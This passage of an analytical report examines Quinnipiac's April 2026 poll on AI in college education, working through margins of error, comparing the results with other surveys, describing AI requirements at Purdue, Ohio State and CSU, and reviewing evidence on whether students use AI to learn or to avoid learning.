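# Quinnipiac's April 2026 Poll on AI in College Education

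## How the poll was done and what it asked

Between 9 and 13 April 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll, a polling organization at a private university in Connecticut, interviewed 1,210 US adults by telephone about colleges and universities. It published the results on 22 April as its Higher Ed Poll. Four of the questions concerned artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026), has these results:

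- 74% of adults think it very or somewhat important that college students learn in college how to use AI, and 23% think it unimportant.
- 47% think college students are more likely to use AI to avoid learning, and 42% think they are more likely to use it to learn.
- 59% oppose colleges using AI tools to screen applications, and 30% support it.
- 52% oppose colleges using AI to tutor students, and 44% support it.

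Most of the survey was not about AI. Among adults with an associate's degree (usually a two-year degree) or higher, 78% said getting their degree was worth it, and 58% of all adults thought colleges do a good or excellent job of educating their students. Seventy-six percent thought it was good for the country that international students come to study, and 44% wanted the federal government to put more money into student loans.

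### Sample and interviews

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, the organization finds its respondents by random digit dialing. Software generates random phone numbers, both listed and unlisted, and interviewers call them, so nobody can volunteer for the survey. Quinnipiac buys its samples of numbers from Dynata, a data company. Its interviewers, some of them students, dial by hand from 5 to 9 p.m. in the respondent's time zone on weekdays, and also call on weekends. They try each number at least three times before giving up, and they conduct the interview in Spanish if the respondent prefers.

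The nearest guide to the finer details is the sample document that the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) issued for a different survey, conducted on 14–18 May 2026, a month after the Higher Ed Poll. The April counts will have been somewhat different, but the method was presumably the same. In May, interviewers reached 1,316 adults in the contiguous United States, 1,184 on cell phones and 132 (10%) on landlines. When they called a landline, they asked for the adult in the household with the next birthday, a common way to avoid over-representing people who tend to answer the phone.

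Even a well-drawn sample comes out unbalanced, because some kinds of people answer the phone more than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If people under 35 made up 20% of those interviewed but 30% of the adult population, each of them would count as one and a half people. In May the Quinnipiac University Poll weighted its sample to Census figures for region, gender, age, education and race, as well as to the party balance in its own recent polls and the result of the 2024 presidential election. Weighting by party and past vote requires more judgement than weighting to Census figures, since no census counts Republicans and Democrats, and Quinnipiac's general description says only that it may use party and past vote.

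According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *About*, the polling organization is part of the university's Office of Marketing and Communications, and the university funds it in full. A university's marketing office has an obvious interest in hearing that a degree is worth the money, so this arrangement matters mainly for the questions about the value of college. It is less clear which answer about AI tutors would suit the university. Quinnipiac publishes the full results, including unflattering ones such as the 36% of adults who said colleges do a not so good or poor job. It also prints every question word for word, so readers can check the wording for slant.

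### Two April releases and a separate poll in March

Quinnipiac often publishes a single round of interviews in instalments, and this has caused some confusion about which results belong together. On 15 April, a week before the Higher Ed Poll came out, it published *Majority of Voters Blame Trump for Recent Rise in Gas Prices* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), which covers the president, petrol prices and the war with Iran. That release has the same field dates, 9–13 April, but reports 1,028 registered voters and a margin of error of ±3.8 points, which makes it look like a separate survey.

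The Higher Ed Poll and the 15 April release almost certainly come from the same survey. The questions in the 15 April release run from 1 to 10, and those in the Higher Ed Poll run from 11 to 41. Quinnipiac says in its May document that it numbers questions in the order it asks them and publishes the additional ones in successive releases. The sample sizes are also consistent with a single survey. Quinnipiac interviews all adults, registered or not, because it weights to Census figures for the whole adult population, but it reports only registered voters when the subject is politics. The 1,028 voters would then be 85% of the 1,210 adults.

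The four AI results are separate from Quinnipiac's March AI poll, which is reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For that poll, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March and released the AI results on 30 March. That release was also the second instalment of a longer questionnaire. The first fifteen questions had appeared on 25 March in Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War With Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026), and the AI questions began at number 16.

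The two surveys are easy to confuse because both touch on AI and education and they came out within about three weeks of each other. Combs's press report *Help or hindrance?* (2026) kept them separate, giving the April results first and then citing "a previous Quinnipiac survey" for young people's worries about AI and jobs. Quinnipiac has since reused its March title for another AI survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September.

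Quinnipiac's March and April polls differed in ways that matter when comparing their answers. They surveyed different people. In March Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in education (64% said more harm), while in April it asked about particular uses of AI in colleges. The March interviewers also began the AI questions by defining AI as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. The April interviewers gave no definition.

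### The four questions in order

The AI questions were numbers 32 to 35, and they came late in the call.

Question 32 asked how important it is that colleges teach their students how to use AI. Respondents answered very important (42%), somewhat important (32%), not so important (9%) or not important at all (14%). The 74% figure combines the first two answers, so it includes both enthusiasts and people with a mild preference.

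Question 33 asked which use of AI is more likely among college students, learning with its help or using it to avoid learning. The question was forced-choice, with no "both" or "it depends" option. Eleven percent of respondents did not know or did not answer, a group Quinnipiac's tables label DK/NA.

In question 34, interviewers asked whether respondents supported or opposed colleges "using AI tools in screening new student applications". Ten percent gave no opinion.

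Question 35 was about using AI to tutor students. The choices were again support or oppose, and only 5% had no opinion. The wording changed slightly between the last two questions, from "do you support" for screening to "would you support" for tutoring. Respondents could have taken the first to be about something colleges already do and the second to be about a proposal, but it is impossible to tell whether anyone on the phone noticed the difference.

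The poll did not define its central terms. "AI" might have meant a chatbot to one respondent and any automated scoring system to another. "Screening" could mean software that checks whether an application is complete, or software that rejects applicants before a person reads their applications. A "tutor" could replace a human teacher or help students late at night when no human is available. Someone who opposed AI tutoring because they pictured it replacing human tutors may not disagree with someone who supported it as extra help with homework.

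Quinnipiac polling analyst Tim Malloy wrote that Americans were choosing "human eyeballs over faceless algorithms" for selecting and tutoring students, which goes a little beyond the wording of the questions. Respondents were asked whether they supported or opposed each use of AI, and neither question offered humans as the alternative. Malloy's interpretation of why they answered as they did is plausible, but the results might have been quite different if a question had asked them to choose between a human reader and software, or had allowed for both together.

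By the time the interviewers reached question 32 they had already asked a good deal about college. Questions 11 to 31 covered:

- how well colleges educate their students, and how much graduates and society benefit from a degree
- whether colleges have a good or bad influence on six things, among them independent thinking, political views and the ability to get a good job
- whether the respondent's own degree was worth it, and why
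- three-year degrees, international students and federal student loans

Nobody heard all of these questions, since some were only for people with degrees and others depended on an earlier answer. Based on a count of the questionnaire, a respondent with a degree would typically have heard about 18 questions on college before the first one on AI, and one without a degree about 13. Registered voters, at least, heard the ten numbered questions on Trump, petrol and Iran before the ones on college.

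### The margin of error, worked through

Quinnipiac reports a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points for the Higher Ed Poll, "including the design effect". A reader who applies the 3.5 points directly to the gap between two answers will get one of the four results wrong.

The margin of error accounts for chance in who was sampled. Another 1,210 adults, picked the same way in the same week, would have given slightly different percentages. Pollsters set the margin so that the range it gives would include the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a candidate who polls at 40% with a 3-point margin of error, which means the candidate's actual support is likely between 37% and 43%.

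In a simple random sample every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. The margin on a percentage p from n people is then

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that takes in 95% of a bell curve. The result is largest when p is 50%, and pollsters usually quote that worst case for the whole survey. For 1,210 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,210) = 0.028, or ±2.8 points.

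Quinnipiac's ±3.5 is wider because its sample is not a simple random one. Weighting makes some respondents count more than others, and a percentage that depends heavily on a few people varies more from sample to sample. Suppose half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The average weight would still be 1, but the average squared weight would be 1.25. By the usual approximation, this multiplies the sampling variance by 1.25, a factor called the design effect.

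Quinnipiac does not print the design effect for the Higher Ed Poll, but the margin of error implies it. A simple random sample would need 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.035)² = 784 people for a margin of ±3.5 points. The poll surveyed 1,210, so the design effect is about 1,210 / 784 = 1.54, and the weighted results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 784. For the 654 respondents with an associate's degree or higher, Quinnipiac gives a margin of ±4.8 points, which implies nearly the same design effect (1.57) and an effective sample of about 417.

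The margin of error described above applies to a single percentage. Readers usually want to know whether more people gave one answer than another, which depends on the lead, the difference between the two percentages. The lead has a larger margin of error than either percentage alone, because a sample that happens to include too many people with one view will tend to include too few with the other, and both errors change the lead in the same direction.

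In symbols, the variance of p1 is p1(1 − p1)/n, the variance of p2 is p2(1 − p2)/n, and the covariance between them is −p1p2/n. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which simplifies to (p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²)/n. With the effective sample in place of n, the margin on a lead is

1.96 × √((p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²) / 784)

For the question about learning, p1 is 0.47 and p2 is 0.42. Their sum is 0.89, the square of their difference is 0.0025, and the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.8875 / 784) = 0.066. The lead is 5 points with a margin of 6.6. The same calculation for each question gives:

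| Question | Main answers | Lead | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching students to use AI | important 74%, not important 23% | 51 points | ±5.9 |
| How students use AI | avoid learning 47%, learn 42% | 5 points | ±6.6 |
| AI in screening applications | oppose 59%, support 30% | 29 points | ±6.3 |
| AI tutoring | oppose 52%, support 44% | 8 points | ±6.8 |

The leads on teaching and on screening are far too large to be due to sampling error, but the 5-point lead for "avoid learning" could be due to chance. The true gap could be anywhere from about 12 points in that direction to about 2 points in the other. If the public were evenly divided, a sample like this one would show a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about one time in seven. So the poll does not establish that more Americans think students use AI to avoid learning than to learn, although comparing the 5 points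 with the published margin of 3.5 would wrongly suggest that it does.

Tutoring is the close case, with an 8-point lead that is just outside its margin of error of 6.8 points. A poll of an evenly divided public would produce a gap that large only about one time in 45. Quinnipiac rounds to whole percentages, so the lead in the sample could have been as small as 7 points, which is still just outside the margin. The calculation also assumes the same design effect for every question, although in practice it varies. The tutoring lead would fall within the margin only if that question's design effect were above 2.1, compared with the 1.54 implied for the survey as a whole.

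The poll found that 52% of adults oppose AI tutoring, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 48.5% to 55.5%. Opponents very probably outnumber supporters, but they may not be a majority. The 59% who oppose screening are still a majority, at 55.5%, after subtracting the margin.

### Errors outside the margin

The calculations above assume that chance is the only source of error. In its May document, the Quinnipiac University Poll warns that limitations "can come from many potential sources". At least four apply here, and a larger sample would not reduce any of them.

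Many people don't answer calls from unknown numbers or hang up on surveys, and Quinnipiac gives no response rate for the Higher Ed Poll. Weighting corrects for this only to the extent that people who refuse hold similar opinions to people of the same age, education and party who take part. None of the weights Quinnipiac lists for May accounts for how much people use or trust AI. Even after weighting, the sample would be too sceptical of AI if people who avoid survey calls are more comfortable with new technology, and too favourable if they are more suspicious of it. A small bias could matter for tutoring, where moving four in every hundred people from "oppose" to "support" would erase the opposition's lead. Overturning the result on screening would take a shift more than three times as large.

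Wording is the more serious concern for question 33, where respondents had to say which of two things students are "more likely" to do. Many people presumably believe that students do both, and their choice may have depended as much on which phrase was more memorable as on any settled view.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Quinnipiac asked respondents whether students use AI to avoid learning shortly before asking their view on AI tutors. Someone who had just said "avoid learning" might have found it awkward to then support AI tutoring. The earlier question on teaching students to use AI could have had the opposite effect by presenting AI as a skill worth having. Pollsters usually measure such effects by giving half the sample the questions in a different order. Quinnipiac's interviewers ask the questions as they appear in the release, which suggests that everyone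 heard the same sequence. If so, any order effect can't be separated from the answers.

Finally, respondents were talking to a person, who may have been a college student. People tend to shade their answers towards what they think the listener will find reasonable. Quinnipiac University Poll also notes that the university's name shows up on many caller ID displays. Respondents might plausibly go easy on students when a student asks whether students use AI to get out of learning, which would make 47% too low. It is about as plausible that they would want to sound forward-looking and agree that colleges should teach AI, which would make 74% too high. Both are guesses about the direction of any bias, and the published tables offer no way to test them.

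## Teaching students to use AI: 74% call it important

Of the four AI questions in the Higher Ed Poll, the one about teaching students to use AI had the widest agreement and the fewest people without an opinion (3%). Respondents rated such teaching very important (42%), somewhat important (32%), not so important (9%) or not important at all (14%).

The 42% who answered "very important" would not be a majority even at the top of the margin of error (45.5%), so the 74% majority depends on the people who answered "somewhat". About three in five of those who thought the teaching unimportant said it was "not important at all". That looks more like objection than indifference, although Quinnipiac did not ask for reasons.

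### What the question measures

Quinnipiac did not ask about any other subject in the same way or mention cost, so respondents could call teaching AI important without having to rank it against writing, statistics or a foreign language, or consider the expense. Someone who answered "very important" might still oppose a compulsory course, object to a college paying a software company for chatbots, or want to keep AI out of most classes. Quinnipiac also did not specify who should do the teaching.

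The same respondents opposed AI tutoring by 52% to 44%. Since 74% and 52% add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents must have thought it important to teach students to use AI while opposing AI tutoring.

"How to use AI" is also vague. It could mean operating the tools, checking their output, or knowing when not to use them. *AI Skills for College Graduates* (Fried, 2026), a report for the education research organization Ithaka S+R, uses a list of 26 skills drawn up by HiBob, a human resources technology company. The list includes writing a clear prompt, refusing to accept a confident or flattering answer without evidence, and knowing which tasks a person would do better.

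Between 13 and 24 April 2026, starting on the day Quinnipiac finished its interviews, Fried asked 500 instructors at four-year colleges to rate the 26 skills. HiBob had asked 200 US employers to rate the same list in February and March. On average, the two groups agreed about the importance of just one skill, setting realistic expectations for work done with AI. Instructors gave their highest ratings to skills such as responsible use, human accountability, crediting AI's contribution and checking its output. Employers cared more about automation and about redesigning how people and software share work. A professor and a hiring manager could therefore both have told Quinnipiac that teaching students to use AI is "very important" while thinking of quite different courses.

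The instructors in that survey were probably friendlier to AI than instructors in general. Fried invited 28,200 instructors and closed the survey at 500 responses, and several wrote back to decline because they disapproved of AI.

### How other surveys compare

In the closest comparable poll, 72% of 1,214 Americans aged 18 to 34 rated "learning to use AI responsibly" as at least somewhat important for their career and life readiness. The research company Generation Lab conducted the poll online on 5–13 September 2025 for the Sine Institute, a policy institute at American University in Washington. The institute's *Young Voices, New Visions* (2025) reports the main results, and *AI and Career Readiness*, from the university's Kogod School of Business, gives the wording.

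That is almost identical to Quinnipiac's 74%, but the 74% covers adults of all ages, and Quinnipiac's figure for 18- to 34-year-olds was lower, at 66%. The gap could come from chance, the seven months between the polls, or the use of an online panel in one and telephone calls in the other. The wording probably mattered too, because it is hard to oppose doing something "responsibly" and the Sine question was about respondents' own prospects.

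Support in the Sine poll fell as the proposals became more concrete. Sixty percent wanted colleges to hire and train more qualified instructors to teach AI, and 49% supported universities using AI for personalized learning and tutoring. In its press release, the Sine Institute nevertheless reported that three out of four respondents considered responsible AI education "essential", a much stronger claim than "at least somewhat important".

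The poll's best-known finding is that young people had little AI education at school. Only 7% said their high school had encouraged them to use AI, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *Young Americans Want AI Training — But Aren’t Getting It*, and 78% said it had paid AI little attention, discouraged it or banned it. Age explains much of this. People who were 21 or older in September 2025, a group covering 14 of the 17 ages in the poll's range, had usually left high school before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their schools could hardly have encouraged them to use it.

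Three other surveys asked about related points:

- In August 2025 Education Week (2025) reported a poll in which nearly six in ten respondents said it was very important for schools to educate students about technology, "such as AI and responsible social media use", and a quarter said somewhat important. The total is higher than Quinnipiac's, but the mention of social media gave people a second reason to agree.
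- The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 for a report it released on 9 April 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Gen Z reports more negativity about AI, flat usage in survey*. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the relevant result: 52% said they would need to know how to use AI in college or other classes after high school. This was a prediction, and people can expect to need a skill without wanting to learn it.
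- The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveyed more than 1,860 graduating seniors between March and May 2026. In NACE's *Ready or Reluctant* (2026), 40% called AI skills very or extremely important to their future career, 29% somewhat important, and 31% of little or no importance. Half said they were not building any.

The NACE total of 69% is close to Quinnipiac's figure for young adults, even though the seniors were thinking about their own careers. Together, the surveys suggest that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of young adults see some importance in learning to use AI. They are much weaker evidence of how many would sign up for a course.

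Employers are keener on students learning AI. In August 2025, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,030 executives and hiring managers online for AAC&U, a national association of colleges and universities. Nine in ten said it was important for graduates to develop AI-related skills in college, according to AAC&U's *New National Survey Finds Strong Employer Confidence in Higher Education*. Quinnipiac's own sample offers only weak support for such a gap. Among respondents who had some part in hiring at work, 76% called teaching AI important, compared with 73% of other workers, a difference well within sampling error. But Quinnipiac counted anyone who gives input on candidates, and most of those people are presumably not executives.

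Evidence about actual jobs is less settled. NACE's *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) reports that employers said 13.3% of their jobs required AI skills in autumn 2025. NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* reports that in February and March 2026, employers said more than a third of entry-level jobs required them. Only 185 employers answered the later survey, so some of the jump may reflect a change in who responded. Just 16.5% of entry-level job descriptions mentioned AI skills then, up from 10.5%, and 28% of employers said they were seeking early-career staff who could use AI.

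Employers rank several other skills above AI. *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (Gatta, 2026) reported that communication, teamwork, professionalism and critical thinking came top in the same spring survey. GMAC's *2026 Corporate Recruiters Survey Report* (2026), based on more than 620 recruiters of business graduates worldwide, similarly found that communication and adaptability ranked highest, although technology, AI and data skills gained the most importance over the year. Quinnipiac's question could not produce such a ranking because respondents rated AI on its own.

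### What Purdue requires

Universities teach AI in very different ways. Purdue University, a public university in Indiana, has the most formal arrangement. Its trustees approved an "AI working competency" requirement in December 2025. It applies to main-campus students who entered in autumn 2026, the class of 2030. Students who enrolled earlier are exempt, and the regional campuses may consider the requirement later, according to a Purdue University newsletter (2026).

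Students satisfy the requirement by taking one approved course. Purdue University's *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program* lists 22 such courses in all, worth between one and four credit hours, among them AI in Finance and a course on AI in food science. To win approval, a course has to match at least four of the six skills in Purdue University's *Expected Outcomes*:

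1. using critical thinking to make decisions that draw on AI
2. using current AI tools on questions in the field, and comparing them
3. identifying what AI can and cannot do in the field
4. evaluating new developments and planning how to keep up with them
5. explaining how and why one has used AI
6. recognizing the ethical principles and trade-offs in decisions made with AI

The four-out-of-six rule lets departments fit the course to their subject, but two Purdue graduates might have only two of these skills in common. A course could qualify without covering AI's limitations or its ethics. By comparison, a course that counts towards Purdue's written communication requirement has to cover every skill on its list.

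The criteria set out what a course must aim to teach but include no common exam, so the standard a student has to reach depends on the course. No results are available yet because the first students under the rule arrived only this autumn.

Purdue also says the initiative "is not focused on teaching students how to operate AI tools", because most students arrive with some experience of them. That fits a finding from Dartmouth College that 79% of students had taught themselves to use AI. A Quinnipiac respondent who opposed spending tuition money on lessons in writing prompts might not have objected to the initiative as Purdue describes it.

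### Ohio State and California State

Ohio State University began a year earlier but has made less of its programme compulsory. In *AI Fluency*, the university promises that every student from the class of 2029 onwards will graduate fluent in applying AI to their field. New students learn the basics in a required seminar and attend workshops in a first-year series. A full course, "Unlocking Generative AI", is open to all majors but is not described as a requirement.

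The rest is up to the colleges within the university. Ohio State (2026) announced in January that each had written a roadmap for building AI into its degrees, often ending in a final project that uses it. The roadmaps will eventually cover nearly 53,000 undergraduates. They add no credits, so degrees won't get longer, but time spent on AI will have to come from time courses now spend on something else, unless the AI work teaches the existing material just as well. The colleges have outlined ways to measure students' progress, but the announcement contained no measurements.

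The California State University system (CSU), which has 22 campuses and about 470,000 students, started by providing access to AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would offer ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions, to all its students, faculty and staff. Its 18-month contract with OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, cost $17 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026). CSU has since renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). With more than half a million people eligible, that is at most $26 per person per year.

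A licence does not require anyone to learn how to use AI, and many students do not use it. More than 94,000 people responded to a CSU survey in autumn 2025. About 84% of the students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those users had the version the university pays for. Most used the free version.

The survey is also the closest any of the three programmes has come to a result. About 64% of students said AI had affected their learning positively and 35% said negatively, while 65% were sceptical that it was benefiting education overall. These are opinions about AI in general from people who chose to respond, so they do not show whether ChatGPT Edu improved anyone's skills. NPR also noted that the survey had no question about whether people agreed with spending the money.

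Smaller programmes are spreading too. Indiana University's business school now requires every first-year student to take two AI courses, according to Indiana Public Media's *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year* (2026). Quinnipiac University has launched an undergraduate minor in AI, rebuilt an introductory computing course around AI and redesigned a master's degree in applied AI, according to the university's *Quinnipiac preparing students for success with AI* (2025).

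### Objections and replies

One objection is that colleges are moving before they know what to teach. Instructors in Fried's survey strongly disagreed that their institutions had a shared way of assessing AI skills. One wrote that their institution had "announced AI literacy as a top priority—and then did nothing since", and felt "100% unqualified" to teach the subject. Purdue did act, but it took less than four months to go from its trustees' vote to 22 approved courses, and the tools will have changed several times before the first students under the rule graduate.

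Purdue replies that it is teaching judgement, which should outlast any particular product, and that it will update the requirement as the technology changes. This is convincing for skills such as checking claims and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. It is less convincing for the automation and workflow skills that employers rated higher than instructors did, because those depend more on what current software can do.

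A more serious worry is that using AI will stop students from learning what they need to know to use it well. A student who cannot program will struggle to spot a mistake in a chatbot's code. One computer science student at San José State University, part of CSU, told NPR that AI had become "a crutch" in coding assignments, and that trying to learn the basics with it had "led to just not learning basics". Similarly, 90% of the faculty surveyed by AAC&U and Elon University (2026) worried that generative AI would weaken students' critical thinking.

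Haley Oliver-Jischke, the Purdue administrator responsible for academic success, told Indiana Public Media that AI "can't just be a crutch" or replace foundational understanding, because students without that understanding can't tell whether an answer is any good. She concludes that colleges should teach students to protect their own thinking while they use AI. For example, Jennifer Trainor, an English professor at San Francisco State University, has her students brainstorm and draft by hand in class. They may then use AI to edit, but they have to reflect critically on what it changed.

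Trainor's method depends on a teacher who controls when students use the chatbot, so the worry about basic skills applies more strongly to CSU's licence than to a course like hers. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State who co-wrote a petition against renewing the contract, argues that a chatbot that lets students take shortcuts is "cheating our students out of an education". She also objects to AI's environmental impact and its training on copyrighted work, and thinks colleges should be free to refuse it. Better teaching would not resolve those objections, and some of the 14% who told Quinnipiac that teaching students to use AI is "not important at all" may well share them.

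CSU's defenders reply that graduates will need AI at work and that, without a licence, only students who can afford premium versions will have them. The survey figures weaken both arguments. Most students who use ChatGPT already use the free version, so cancelling the contract would not have removed the shortcuts. But if only about one student in five uses the version CSU supplies, the licence does little to equalize access.

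Neither side has direct evidence on whether teaching students to use AI leaves them more capable or more dependent. Purdue is well placed to gather some because its requirement starts with the class of 2030. It could give that class and the class of 2029 the same tests, with and without AI, and compare the results. The comparison would be imperfect because the younger students will have spent more of their school years with chatbots, but it would measure skills directly, unlike the surveys.

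## Whether students use AI to learn or to avoid learning: 47% say avoid, 42% say learn

In question 33 of the Higher Ed Poll, 47% of adults said college students are more likely to use AI to help them avoid learning, and 42% said to help them learn. The other 11% did not know or did not answer, the highest no-opinion share of the four AI questions. The 5-point gap is within sampling error, so the public was about evenly divided, although adults under 35 leaned clearly towards "avoid".

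### A choice between two answers

Respondents who thought students do both had to pick one answer or decline to choose. Some of the 11% who chose neither may have wanted to say "both", but Quinnipiac's tables don't separate them from people who didn't know.

Respondents could also have understood "more likely" in different ways. Some might have estimated whether most students use AI mainly to learn or mainly to avoid work. Others might have considered the purpose of a typical chatbot request, or which use would be more tempting to a tired student with an essay due in the morning.

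Two respondents could agree on how a student uses AI and still give Quinnipiac opposite answers. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain something ten times in a term and once has it write an essay. One respondent might count the uses and answer that the student mostly uses AI to learn, while another might give more weight to the graded essay and answer that the student uses it to avoid learning.

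The phrase "avoid learning" also mixes up motive and effect. A student who has four readings due and asks a chatbot to summarize one is avoiding some reading, but may not be trying to avoid learning.

Most respondents had little first-hand experience of how students use AI. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, about seven in eight of those with a degree had graduated before 2020, well before ChatGPT came out. Some of them presumably teach or have children in college, and some respondents without a degree were probably students themselves. Many others must have relied on the news or on a general view of young people and technology. The 47% and 42% therefore measure beliefs about students, which need to be tested against evidence of what students do.

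### The Dartmouth AI Survey

The most useful survey for this purpose asked students about their own use of AI and about their peers'. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, report its first results. The two researchers work in the economics department at Dartmouth College, a selective college in New Hampshire that also paid for the survey. They questioned three groups between June and September 2026:

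- 1,201 current Dartmouth undergraduates, about a quarter of the student body, whom they contacted by email and offered a $20 gift card
- 332 incoming Dartmouth students, who answered before they arrived
- 1,003 students at four-year colleges around the country, who belong to a panel run by the survey company College Pulse

The third group is the most relevant to Quinnipiac's question. College Pulse surveyed it on 10–23 September, and the researchers weighted the results to be nationally representative, according to Dartmouth's survey page (2026). Weighting cannot remove every difference between students who join a survey panel and those who don't. The sample also leaves out two-year colleges, which many of Quinnipiac's respondents would have counted as colleges.

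The Dartmouth results are unweighted. Women make up 56% of the undergraduate sample but 50% of all undergraduates, and international students make up 26% of the sample but 13% of all undergraduates. The researchers report each group separately, so these imbalances don't affect the national figures.

Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives the national results for six uses of AI:

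| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | −3 points |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| Summarizing readings | 39% | 60% | +21 points |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | +31 points |
| Getting problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% | +38 points |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% | +42 points |

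More than five times as many students say they use AI to explain a concept as say they use it to get answers they don't try to understand. When asked about their peers, students report the helpful and harmful uses almost equally often. The public's near-even split therefore looks much more like students' opinion of one another than like their account of themselves.

Current Dartmouth undergraduates have an even lower opinion of their peers. Only 17% said they used AI to draft essays, but 63% thought their peers did, according to a Dartmouth news release (2026). That gap is 46 points, compared with 31 nationally, although one might expect students at a small residential college to know each other's habits better than most.

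In the national sample, 84% of students said that using AI for writing can hurt the development of writing skills, as did 92% of Dartmouth undergraduates. These answers aren't evidence of misuse, because a student who believes this could either avoid AI when writing or use it anyway. In the national sample, 52% also said that working back and forth with AI produces better work than either they or the AI would produce alone. That answer is about the quality of the work and doesn't show how much students learned from doing it.

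### Why students' answers about themselves and their peers differ

The simplest explanation is that students under-report their own misuse. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think this is "undoubtedly" part of the reason. Students have reason to under-report, because using AI to get answers may break a course's rules and students themselves disapprove of it. MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,214 people aged 12 to 29 by the research organization RAND. Most did not consider using AI for school to be cheating in general, but they did consider it cheating to use AI to get homework answers.

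The differences in the table fit this explanation. The two figures nearly match for asking AI to explain something, which students have no reason to hide, and the gap is widest for pasting text, the most embarrassing use on the list. But the gap would also be widest there if students were honest about themselves and thought too badly of others, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

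*Underreporting of AI use* (2026), by Ling, Kale and Imas at the University of Chicago, makes the strongest case for under-reporting. In their anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates, about 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said the average student did. The researchers then asked a separate group of 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Students in that group said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said the true figure was probably close to 90%, but acknowledged that the researchers had no record of actual use to check it against.

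The gap between 60% and 90% could appear without anybody lying. If 60% of students really used AI, the average student would be a user, and an honest, well-informed group would unanimously say so. The difference in reported frequency is harder to explain this way. Students most often said they used AI on zero or one day a week, but their median answer for other students was four to five days. Either answer could still be wrong, and the group asked about other students could only guess why those students used AI.

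There is better evidence that students hide their AI use from people they know. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, most of those interviewed concealed their use from classmates and instructors, for instance by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Hiding AI use from a professor in the same room is different from lying in an anonymous survey. This concealment also makes the high peer figures more puzzling, because it should make AI use look less common than it is.

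A more rigorous method is the list experiment. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and give both the same list of activities, but add the sensitive activity to the second group's list. Respondents say only how many they have done, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. If the first group averages 2.0 activities and the second 2.3, about 30% of students have done the sensitive one.

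*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed AI cheating when asked directly. The title of the newsletter post *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* gives the size of the effect, and the post dates the data, from nearly 1,400 students, to May 2023. If American students in 2026 under-reported by the same factor, about a third would actually be getting answers without trying to understand them, and about a quarter would be pasting AI text. These are rough guesses because the data come from another country and are about three years older than the poll. Even with that much lying, each practice would still involve only a minority of students.

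The largest American study found less cheating, though it is older. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues used an indirect method to survey more than 95,000 students at 20 research universities in spring 2024. They found that at least 9% of students who used AI had used it to cheat. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so this is roughly 6% of all respondents. In an interview with Kapoor, also of Berkeley, Chirikov said the survey already feels like it is "from a past life". He called the cheating estimate conservative because it counts only students who recognized that they were breaking the rules.

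The other main explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers misuse AI, just as researchers have found that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* makes this comparison when discussing its own results. 78% of students said they always or usually followed their courses' AI policies, but 80% thought their peers did so only sometimes, rarely or never. Either most students are wrong about their peers or many are misreporting their own conduct. Instructors who volunteered distributed the survey to their classes, and 40% of the 1,611 respondents came from the business school, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole university.

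Students who wrongly believe that half the class is pasting in AI answers have a reason to start doing the same, which could make the belief partly true. In the Dartmouth survey, 39% of the national sample felt they had to use AI because their peers did, and 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair.

Then there is the question of what "my peers do it" means. Each 49% or 50% in the table is the share of students who said yes about their peers, which is different from an estimate that half of all students misuse AI. A student who knows of one friend who pastes text might truthfully say that peers do it. If a share p of students do something, and a respondent knows the habits of k other students chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them does it is

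1 − (1 − p)^k

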